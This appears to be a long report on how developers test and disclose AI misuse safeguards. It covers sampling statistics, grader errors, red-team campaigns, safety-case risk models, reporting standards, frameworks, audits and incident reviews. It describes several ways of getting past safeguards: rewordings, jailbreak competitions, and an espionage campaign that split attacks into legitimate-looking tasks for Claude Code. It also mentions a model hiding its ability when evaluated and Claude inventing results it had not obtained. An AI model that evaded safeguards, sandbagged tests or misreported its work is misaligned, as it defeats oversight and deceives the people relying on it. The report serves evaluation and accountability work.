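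Testing only one response to each request can also miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 openly harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of them. When the researchers collected 10,000 varied responses to each request from the same model, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

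These figures depend heavily on the automated grader, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge can make mistakes. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" response for 63 per cent of requests even if every response were harmless. The number of responses is also a poor guide to the strength of a test. Each model in the study gave more than three million responses, but to only 313 different requests.

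### Red-team campaigns and positive controls

An expert red teamer who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial. The messages are steps in a single attempt, so the formula for independent requests doesn't apply to them. A second trial requires a different person to start again without shared notes. If GAO's investigators had got nothing useful from their more than 300 prompts, that would have counted as one failed trial.

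Counted this way, red teaming usually produces very small samples. If five independent campaigns all fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 45 per cent. But one failed campaign by a skilled team can reveal more than hundreds of fixed prompts, if we know how often that team succeeds when a weakness exists.

To learn this, testers need a positive control: a model known to have the capability in question. They run the same procedure on it and record how often the procedure brings the capability out. They also need an estimate of how often the procedure would report success against a model whose risk is acceptable. The likelihood ratio for one failed campaign is then:

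(1 − success rate on high-risk models) ÷ (1 − success rate on acceptable models)

If a red team succeeds 90 per cent of the time against weak systems and 10 per cent of the time against strong ones, the ratio of its failure rates is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, so a single failure reduces the odds of high risk by a factor of nine. Two independent failures reduce them by a factor of 81. If the success rates are 90 and 85 per cent, one failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5, because the team gets past almost any system and its failure was probably bad luck. Interpreting a failure therefore requires both success rates, but developers often give only the rate against weak systems.

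According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them. Even when they do report it, a few runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If a team succeeds in five out of five control runs, its true success rate could still be as low as 55 per cent. The control may also be easier than the model under test. If that model recognises the evaluation and hides its ability while the control does not, the calculation will overstate what the team's failure proves.

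As a positive control for safeguards, the developer could plant a weakness in a copy of the deployed system without telling the testers. If the testers miss it, their failure to find any in the real system means little.

Kaur's reporting template collects these quantities in 22 fields, to complete for each harm and each model. The main ones might look like this for an invented test of fraud requests:

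| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and misuser | Impersonation fraud by a small group with ordinary computer skills |
| What counts as one trial | One typed request, with one response |
| Trials and harmful responses | 520 and 0 |
| Clusters | 10 requests per template, correlation 0.1 |
| Effective sample | 274 |
| 95% upper bound | 0.57%, or about 1.1% allowing for clusters |
| Likelihood ratio, 1% against 0.5% | 0.07, or about 0.25 allowing for clusters |
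| Conclusion supported | The odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about four, for requests like these |

If the 520 requests were independent, they would support a fourteenfold shift. The conclusion here differs only because the requests are clustered. Other fields cover the positive control, the gap between test requests and real ones, and whether the harm is probably too rare for any affordable test to certify.

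### Requests outside the test

Each of these bounds applies only to requests like those tested. For example, another 10,000 typed requests would tighten the bound for typed requests but establish nothing about spoken ones. Kaur makes the general point that without some assumption connecting the test requests to real ones, a null result places no upper limit on the real rate of harm.

Even small changes in wording can affect how likely a model is to give a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had a separate language model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat safeguards, and estimated the chance that each version would produce a harmful response. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19 per cent for the worst rewording. A developer that tested only the original wording would almost certainly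 have seen no harmful responses, even in 10,000 attempts.

According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a null result puts an upper limit on the risk of multi-step misuse only when combined with a model of what an attacker loses when a step fails. Someone who can immediately retry a blocked step is more likely to succeed eventually than someone who must start again from the beginning.

### Comparing harmful-response rates

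Developers also use harmful-response rates to argue that one system is safer than another, or that an update has helped. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such a comparison is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI systems, but their examples come from published studies whose methods others can inspect.

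One study they criticise reported that a method of getting past a model's safeguards succeeded for 89 per cent of requests, compared with 31 per cent for a rival method. The testers had generated 392 responses to each request with the first method and scored the most harmful-looking one, but had scored only a single response with the second. The two percentages therefore measured different things. If each response has an independent 1 per cent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98 per cent of the time. The same problem would arise if a developer compared the best of many attempts against its old model with a single attempt against its new one.

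The test prompts may be a poor measure of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the prompts were about political activities, and they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, clearly not violate it for two, and be borderline for seven. A model that answered all ten would look dangerous even if most of its answers were acceptable.

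Grading errors can also make equally safe systems look different. The measured rate is, on average:

(share of harmful responses caught × true rate) + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In one of the paper's examples, two systems both give harmful responses half the time, and the grader is 80 per cent accurate on each. Yet the grader flags 46 per cent of the first system's responses as harmful and 60 per cent of the second's. It follows that the grader catches 76 per cent of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its harmless ones, compared with 90 and 30 per cent for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a grader's errors separately for each system.

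Grading errors also affect a null result. If a grader catches only 76 per cent of harmful responses, finding none in 520 requests puts the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses at about 0.75 per cent, rather than 0.57. A developer can measure how many the grader catches by mixing known harmful responses into those it grades.

Comparing two systems' failure rates also takes far more data than putting an upper limit on one system's rate. Kaur calculates that a developer would need about 3,679 requests per system for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. With AdvBench's 520 requests, the chance is about 23 per cent. If a new model's score is not significantly better than the old one's, the test may have been too small to detect an improvement.

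### Forecasting harm at public scale

Some researchers try to estimate rare harms without waiting for them to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful output, even when the model usually refused. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

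The logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in requests. For example, if the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.01 per cent chance of producing harm and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance, the logarithms are −4 and −3. The second is three-quarters of the first, so the next would be −2.25, and the riskiest of 10,000 requests should have about a 0.6 per cent chance. Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a test and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

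In tests that used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a problem needs attention, but when the forecast is 1 per cent, the true value could still be 0.1 or 10 per cent. Across the full set of such tests, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one chosen harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to compute than the probability of any useful harmful answer.

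The method assumes that later requests resemble those in the test and that users don't adapt, although people who misuse models often do. It also needs good estimates of very small probabilities. Angell and colleagues obtain these by altering a model so that it produces harmful responses more often, then counting each response as less than one to compensate. If the altered model gives a particular response 1,000 times as often as the original, that response counts as one-thousandth of a response. They could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, but their technique requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but outsiders usually don't for closed-weight models.

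In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a different method, which OpenAI uses before releasing a model. They take conversations from an earlier model, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next response. In a study of GPT-5.4, they looked at types of undesired behaviour whose frequency changed by at least half. According to the paper's online summary, this method correctly predicted whether each type would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a set of challenging prompts.

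Replaying conversations makes the test requests more realistic, but it can't measure behaviour too rare to appear in the sample. It also misses requests that people will make only once the new model is available. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this line of research "still in its infancy", so an assessor shouldn't substitute its forecasts for evidence about rare catastrophic harms.

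### From test results to a risk estimate

A harmful-response rate omits how many people would attempt misuse and what they would do with the responses, so it is not an estimate of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could include both. In its hypothetical example, an AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, so the developer must argue that the safeguards keep the risk low.

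Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the pathway. Red teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how long they take. A separate team measures how much time account bans would add. The developer then feeds the total into an uplift model, which estimates yearly harm as:

attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success depends on how long a person keeps trying, so the model averages it over people who give up at different times. Uplift is the harm expected with the safeguarded assistant minus the harm expected with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for harm with no assistant mistakenly uses the chance of success with an assistant that has no safeguards.)

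In this invented example, 100 people a year attempt an attack that would do $10 million of damage. Half give up after 30 days and the other half after 90. The red team finds that getting past the assistant's safeguards adds two days to every day of work with it. After 90 days, a misuser has therefore got only as far as they would have in 30 days without the safeguards.

| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
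|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in 30 days | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of success in 90 days | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | 2 | 12.5 | 3 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $125 million | $30 million |

The assistant adds $10 million of expected damage a year with its safeguards and $105 million without them. If the developer's limit is $20 million, this supports releasing the safeguarded version.

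### The most fragile inputs

The time needed to defeat the safeguards is the only input that comes directly from the safeguard tests, and it can change suddenly. Suppose someone publishes a method that cuts the extra time from two days to half a day. People who try for 30 and 90 days would then get as far as they would in 20 and 60 days without safeguards. If the chances of success at those points are 3 and 12 per cent, the expected number of successes rises from 3 to 7.5 and the added damage from $10 million to $55 million. The original red-team result would then be out of date, though it may have been accurate at the time.

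Clymer and colleagues therefore want red teaming to continue after release, with a commitment to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of finding a problem. In their simulation, risk exceeds the limit three months after a general method appears. The one-month deadline is an arbitrary placeholder, and the three-month figure depends on their example settings. A fraudster might get what they need in an afternoon, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests.

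If the red team spends 200 hours without fulfilling any request, the developer knows that this team needed more than 200 hours, but not whether 201 or 20,000 would have been enough. The risk estimate then depends on how the developer extrapolates beyond 200 hours.

The number of attempts comes from experts, who disagreed widely about such quantities in Murray and colleagues' study, and any error in it changes the estimate of added damage proportionally. If 300 people try instead of 100, the added damage triples to $30 million. The model also assumes that the number stays fixed from year to year, although an easy-to-use assistant might encourage more people to try. The added damage also depends on how long people persist, and would double to $20 million if everyone in the example kept trying for 90 days.

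The developer also has to estimate how much the assistant would help without safeguards. Even a randomised trial may leave a wide range for this estimate, as the trial with 153 novices did. In the model, the assistant affects risk only through time, so the model would not account for an assistant that made a successful attack more destructive.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false, but argue that developers can choose values that overstate the risk. Choosing such values for every input could make a fairly safe system look dangerous, and they warn against estimates that repeatedly raise false alarms. AISI, the UK institute that collaborated on the work, presents the safety case in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one possible route, alongside arguments that an AI model lacks dangerous capabilities or that society can withstand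 the misuse.

A developer can find the inputs that matter most by changing one at a time and checking whether the decision changes. In the example, tripling the number of attempts from 100 to 300 pushes the added damage above the $20 million limit, and more red teaming couldn't show which number is the better estimate. The developer would have to support its estimate with evidence about past attacks and the people who might attempt new ones.

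## What to publish so that outsiders can check coverage

Outsiders can challenge a developer's risk estimate only if they can see what went into it. To check its coverage, they need the seven things in the table, which gives an invented example of each for the assistant whose voice feature could help fraudsters.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Pathways considered and excluded | 12 pathways listed. Blackmail with faked recordings excluded because the assistant can't imitate a particular person |
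| Coverage table | Persuasion by voice: one test. Collecting the money: none |
| Test conditions | English only, 20 exchanges per call, web search on |
| Version tested | The released version, and a copy with its filters off |
| Counts with uncertainty | 6 harmful calls in 400 with filters on (1.5 per cent, 95 per cent range 0.6 to 3.2) |
| Result that would have changed the decision | More than 12 harmful calls in 400 would have delayed the voice feature. Set before testing |
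| Known gaps | No test in Spanish, which a fifth of customers use |

The list should include rejected pathways, with reasons. Otherwise a reader can't distinguish a pathway that experts discussed and dismissed from one that nobody thought of. The sixth item shows whether the test result could have changed the developer's decision about whether to launch the voice feature. For the counts, a developer can use Kaur's reporting template.

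Readers also need the reasoning that connects the tests to the conclusion. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe because it did badly in tests. The testers must have considered every relevant threat, a model that fails the test task must be unable to do the real one, and the testers must have got the model to perform as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate.

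They think developers might be able to justify all three for misuse. But they also say that many assumptions behind evaluations cannot currently be well justified, so their rule might stop much current development. A regulator that considers this too drastic could still require developers to publish the list.

### The STREAM reporting standard

The most detailed checklist for such reports is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies.

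| Group | Criteria | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which misuser and which capability does the test concern? |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and did the graders agree? |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | 3 | Which version, safeguards and tools did the testers use? |
| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain is the score? |
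| Baseline performance | 5 | How well did people do, and who were they? |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What would have changed the conclusion? |

Fewer than 28 apply to any one test, since some concern human graders and others automated ones.

On each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and a full point if it also meets a further requirement. Extra details can't make up for a missing minimum. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a 95 per cent confidence interval. For full credit, the report must also say how many times the testers ran the test and give the interval in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. McCaslin and colleagues award half points to recognise honest effort, but they consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it earns full credit on every criterion.

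The threat-relevance criteria are the most relevant to coverage. To earn half credit on the first criterion, a report must name the capability the test measures and describe the threat model, including the type of misuser, the means of attack and the AI capability that would help. To earn full credit, it must also explain why the test is a suitable measure and state any major limitations.

The standard's sample answer concerns a small group that wants to make a dangerous pathogen and has about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree. Its premise is that specialised laboratory technique holds many such groups back, so the model is tested on solving problems in virology experiments. One stated limitation is that the questions do not specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons. The answer supplies most of a row in a coverage table, including the misuser, the likely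 bottleneck and the reason for matching the test to it.

The second criterion covers how much a score can prove. The report must at least state whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, it must give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence, justify them, and say whether the developer set them before or after running the test. In the sample answer, a score below 60 per cent, the level reached by science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. A higher score would be only minor evidence for it and would call for more tests.

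The third criterion requires at least one sample question and answer, which may be partly blacked out. Full credit also requires a statement of whether the question is typical.

Under a later STREAM criterion, a report should state what evidence would have overturned the developer's overall conclusion. In the sample answer, the developer would have raised the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions held, one of which was that a red team got past the safeguards in at least 40 per cent of attempts. The developer had given the conditions to British and American government institutes before testing. For full credit, however, a developer need only disclose whether it registered its conditions in advance, so one that did not can still get the full point by disclosing that. STREAM grades disclosure, so a report can score well even if the test it describes was poor.

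The criteria on elicitation matter because a model's score can vary widely with how it is tested. In one of the standard's invented examples, a model averages 47.3 per cent under standard conditions and 63.7 per cent with better supporting software, more time and the best of five answers counted. If the cut-off were 60 per cent, the model would appear safe only in the first test.

STREAM's main weakness for checking coverage is that it starts from the tests a developer chose to run. McCaslin and colleagues say that describing the threat models helps readers spot gaps, and they ask for the main ones in their template. But the criteria don't include listing the pathways the developer excluded or the steps it didn't test. A developer could earn full marks for three tests of laboratory knowledge without disclosing that it had no tests on obtaining materials. Publishing a coverage table alongside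 the STREAM answers would fill this gap.

### Three biology assessments

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared STREAM with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others lacked. All three were weaker on sample test material and detailed lists of elicitation conditions. The reports came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it.

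The same three reports illustrate the earlier complaint that developers rarely explain why their results indicate safety. The table checks their biology sections against part of the list of needs.

| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Present: "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats | Present: does not yet consistently or completely help people through key bottleneck stages | Present: below the level that requires stronger safeguards |
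| Test results | Present: four tests | Partial: six multiple-choice tests, but no results from red teaming | Present: several tests |
| Comparison with people | Present: matched or beat experts on three tests | Absent | Present: a controlled trial of AI assistance |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Absent | Absent | Partial: thresholds for many tests, mostly without saying what they mean |

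o3's results looked alarming, but OpenAI placed the model just below its threshold for high risk without explaining how it got from the scores to that judgement. It may have been right. In the later laboratory trial with 153 novices, people using models of that generation completed the core tasks no more often than people using the internet alone. But nobody reading the o3 report could have known whether OpenAI was relying on the difficulty of laboratory work or on something else.

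The cybersecurity sections had similar problems. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, yet its Deep Research system had solved 70 per cent of them. OpenAI did not say what share would be sufficient. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better on three practice networks than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them, but it gave no scores.

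The way a score counts repeated attempts can change the result substantially. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow the model several attempts. The test did not measure misuse, but the same change could make a reassuring misuse result worrying. A report should state how many attempts each task allowed and which attempts counted.

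### Results with and without safeguards

Readers also need to know which safeguards were on for each score. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done this for its model o1. Anthropic had published capability results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave only results with safeguards.

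In a demonstration by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50 per cent of them and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two models equally risky. The researchers did not have access to versions without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. Their argument doesn't depend on these particular models, which are now old.

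Results without safeguards can also understate what a model can do. McCaslin and colleagues point out that on two chemical and biological tests, o1 did better with its safeguards than without them. Retraining o1 to stop refusing may have damaged its other abilities. Publishing both scores lets readers notice this, and the developer should treat the higher one as the better guide to capability.

Refusals also complicate capability scores. SecureBio tested a pre-release model in 2026 on several biology question sets and compared it with other models after correcting for refusals. On two of the sets, only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had higher corrected scores, and those models refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 32 of the other 40 correctly, its raw score is 32 per cent and its corrected score is 80 per cent. The raw score may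 understate the model's capability, but the corrected score could overstate it if the model refused the hardest questions. A report should therefore give the number of questions asked, refused and answered correctly.

### How the developer chose the questions

Some 2026 reports disclose the limits of their tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes a test of prohibited content that uses conversations based on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

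That warning matters most when a reader compares a new model with an old one. Suppose two models each mishandle 5 per cent of conversations, and their failures are independent. If the developer builds a test entirely from the old model's failures, the old model fails every question and the new one fails about 5 per cent. The new model looks twenty times safer, although the two are equally safe in ordinary use. OpenAI's test may be less extreme, but a developer that selects questions this way should say which models' failures it used and also run both models on a random sample of conversations.

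In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns against tracking progress by comparing one system card with the next, because its policies, graders, datasets and other details change over time. It published fresh scores for an earlier model alongside the new model's, which is the right way to compare models. A developer could also give each test a version number and announce when it changes the questions or the grader.

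### What safety frameworks disclose

A company's safety framework is a natural place for a standing list of pathways, because it describes how the company intends to assess every release, whereas a system card covers only one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI first published in December 2025 and later revised, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18.

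One criterion is whether a company uses risk models for every type of risk it has identified and publishes those models with any dangerous details removed. A risk model describes how a risk could lead to harm.

| Score for published risk models | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Meta, xAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
| 10% | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver |
| 0% | Microsoft |

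Meta's framework describes specific scenarios, such as an automated attack on a well-defended company network, and names the abilities an AI model would need. xAI lists five steps in the design of a biological or chemical weapon. These examples show that a company can publish part of a pathway without giving instructions. But publishing a pathway doesn't guarantee that a company has safeguards against it, as xAI scored 5 per cent for its measures to reduce risk, the lowest of the twelve.

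Companies less often explained why they left risks out. OpenAI scored 50 per cent for explaining its exclusions, Anthropic and G42 scored 25, and the other nine scored 10 or less. Cohere did explain that it excluded radiological and nuclear weapons because research on the likelihood of such harms was immature. Stating a reason lets critics dispute it instead of having to guess why a harm was left out. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a process to find kinds of risk it had not already listed.

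The grades depend on judgement, and they cover only the frameworks, so a company that published detailed pathways in its system cards would get no credit for them. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI graded. SaferAI also acknowledges that it helped write G42's framework. But it published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company or critic can dispute any of them.

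### What the law adds

Laws now refer to these frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier AI to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used only internally. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

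The AI Office can compare a framework with the code's criteria. In California, anyone can read the framework, but the fine depends on what the company promised. A missing test is a violation if the framework says that the company will test the bottleneck of every high-severity pathway, but probably not if it says that the company "may consider" further tests "as appropriate". SaferAI found this kind of noncommittal language in most frameworks, and fines for broken promises give companies a reason to keep using it.

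A fine of this kind is also easier to impose for a missing document than for a missing pathway. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without a system card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results, and anyone could see that the card did not exist. To show that an assessment had overlooked a pathway, a regulator would first need its own list of pathways, and would then have to show that the framework required the company to consider the missing one.

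Audits can have the same limitation. In the framework that SaferAI graded, Anthropic promised a review by outsiders about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewers could confirm that staff ran every planned test without checking whether the plan included the right ones. Lawmakers who want audits to check coverage would have to require auditors to judge the list of pathways, how well the tests match the steps, and the reasons for exclusions.

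### Secrecy and checking

Publishing everything would help some people misuse AI. A detailed account of how to make a pathogen could serve as instructions, and a list of untested pathways could show them where safeguards are likely to be weak. Fraud pathways need less secrecy, because police forces and banks already describe them to warn the public. A developer can protect sensitive details by redacting them, showing them to an auditor in confidence, or letting outsiders run their own tests.

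| Approach | What it allows outsiders to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The structure of the list, the counts and most test conditions | The developer decides what to hide |
| Confidential access | The withheld steps, gaps and results, through an auditor | The public has to trust the auditor |
| Outside tests | How the system behaves on pathways that the outsiders chose | They don't show what the developer's assessment covered |

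Redaction works well when the sensitive part is small. A sample question in STREAM has the pathogen's name and the genetic changes redacted but still shows how hard the task is. In a coverage table, a developer could list the step "obtain restricted materials" without explaining how to do it. It could also publish the number of known gaps at each level of severity and withhold their details until it has closed them.

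Companies could also use redaction to hide embarrassing facts. McCaslin and colleagues therefore allow a company to withhold sensitive details only if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides a statement about them for the report. The statement should specify what the body examined, as in "we read all 14 withheld rows and agree that each has a test at the bottleneck", rather than just say "we reviewed the methodology".

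The developer can also prove later that it did not change a secret table after seeing the results. Before testing, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the table's file. Even a tiny change to the file would produce a different string, so an auditor can check that the table is the original.

Confidential access lets an auditor see far more than the public can. Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to be able to test models without their safeguards, under strict security, because the institutes can't otherwise verify a company's claims about capability. An auditor who lacks time to check everything can check a sample. Suppose a table has 100 withheld entries, and the auditor checks 20 at random and finds no errors. If 13 or more entries were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include none of them less than 5 per cent of the time, so the auditor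 can be fairly confident that no more than 12 are wrong.

Sampling checks only the entries already on the developer's list. To look for missing pathways, the auditor should write a separate list before reading the developer's, then use capture–recapture to estimate from their overlap how many pathways are on neither list.

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to publish bad news. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored zero on whether they had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. To deal with this, a contract could let the developer remove dangerous details but not conclusions, and let a government institute settle disputes about what may be removed.

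Outsiders who run their own tests, as GAO did, don't depend on the developer's account. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, had published results for 78 models by December 2026, including several released the month before. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data. For chemical weapons, it reports a 1.4 per cent chance that a single attack gets past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If 50 attacks were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 51 per cent for Astra and 95 per cent for Neon.

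Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to defeat safeguards for prizes. In November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Only 2.8 per cent of the messages succeeded, but 1,179 participants (26 per cent) had at least one success. The share of participants who succeeded is more useful for estimating how many people could get past safeguards. Participants were competing for prizes and sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, so neither figure applies directly to criminals.

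Keeping questions private protects dangerous details and keeps the test fresh, but it also prevents readers from checking the tester's coverage. A reader who sees "Chemical Misuse Safeguards: 1.4 per cent" can't tell which steps of which pathways the questions cover. None of Gray Swan's nine risk areas is specifically about fraud, so readers may learn little about the invented assistant from the tracker. Outside testers should therefore publish coverage tables too, with the same redactions they would accept from a developer.

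The three approaches can support one another. A developer could publish the redacted table and give an auditor the full one. The auditor could then choose ten pathways, including some from the withheld list of gaps, and commission outsiders to test them without telling the developer which pathways were chosen. The published report would give the number of pathways on which the safeguards failed. It would describe each failure only after the developer had fixed it or a set deadline had passed.

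## Using incidents after release to re-examine the assessment

A single case of misuse after release can reveal a mistake in the assessment that the developer, its auditors and outside testers all missed. To find it, the developer can ask the same five questions after every serious incident.

| Question | Repair if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Was the pathway on the list? | Add it, and find out which experts or records would have suggested it |
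| Did a test cover the step where the system helped? | Write one, and record it in the coverage table |
| Did the test resemble what the misuser did? | Change the conditions that differed, in this test and in others that share them |
| Was the test strong enough for the conclusion? | Run more independent trials, try harder to get harmful help, or claim less |
| Did the developer act on the result? | Change who can delay or restrict a release, and on what evidence |

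Suppose fraudsters use the invented assistant's voice feature to rob Spanish-speaking customers. The developer had listed this pathway and tested persuasion by voice, but only in English, so the answer to the third question is no. The developer should add Spanish calls and check its other English-only tests. Running more English calls would not help. More testing also would not help if a good test had revealed the danger and a manager had released the feature anyway.

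The answer to all five questions can be yes. In the invented safety case described earlier, the developer accepted an assistant that it expected to add one successful attack a year. If one such attack happens, the assessment's prediction was correct. Critics may still argue that the developer should not have accepted that much harm, but better tests would not settle that argument.

### What one incident proves

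People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Suppose a developer correctly estimates that each of 20 independent pathways has a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious incident within a year. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so one incident is no sign of a bad assessment. If the estimates were correct, four or more incidents would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, so that many would suggest the estimates were too low.

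An incident on one pathway is still evidence about that pathway. If the developer put the yearly chance of such an incident at 5 per cent and a critic put it at 20, the incident is four times as likely if the critic was right. An observer who gave the critic's figure a 10 per cent chance of being the correct one should now raise that to about 31 per cent.

To limit hindsight bias, reviewers should judge the assessment using only documents that existed on the day of release. The developer can also mix it with assessments of other systems that had no known incidents, without telling the reviewers which is which. If a weakness in this assessment is just as common in the others, it may need fixing, but it probably doesn't explain the incident. This blinding works only if the reviewers haven't heard about the incident.

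The next table applies the five questions to three cases from 2025 and 2026. "Not public" means the documents discussed below aren't enough to answer the question.

| Question | Espionage with Claude | Images made with Grok | Biology requests to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed? | Cyberattacks yes, this pathway not public | Not in X's published risk reports | Biological weapons yes, poisons unclear |
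| Tested? | Not public | Not public | Yes, for biological weapons |
| Realistic? | Not public | Not public | Partly |
| Strong enough? | Not public | Not public | Enough to show that some failures remained |
| Acted on? | Not public | Not public | Yes at release, unclear afterwards |

### Espionage with Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, and later confirmed a handful of break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main stages, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to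 ten minutes reviewing its work.

Anthropic clearly had cyberattacks on its list. It says its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and it had already investigated attackers who used Claude while directing the work themselves. Anthropic had predicted further progress, but its investigators were struck by how quickly real attacks changed. It has not made public whether its list included an attack carried out mostly by Claude.

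Anthropic names the product but not the version of Claude behind it, so readers of the report can't tell which system card describes the relevant tests before release. Even if the model was Claude Opus 4, released that spring, a comparison with those tests would be limited, because Anthropic gave no scores for that model's attacks on practice networks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking completed none of five practice-network attacks unaided. When testers gave it a rough plan, it occasionally completed two of the easier ones. These results can't be applied to Claude, but they suggest that testing a model without human help could understate the risk from a partly automated attack.

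The espionage case supports the same conclusion. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. In an unaided test, such an error could end the attempt, but a human operator can notice it and tell the model to try again. A more realistic test would include an operator who checks progress for a few minutes every few hours.

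The group also hid its purpose and divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. A safeguard test made up of single, openly criminal requests would not have resembled this attack. Monitoring over time eventually detected the sustained activity that checks on individual requests had missed, but some break-ins had already succeeded.

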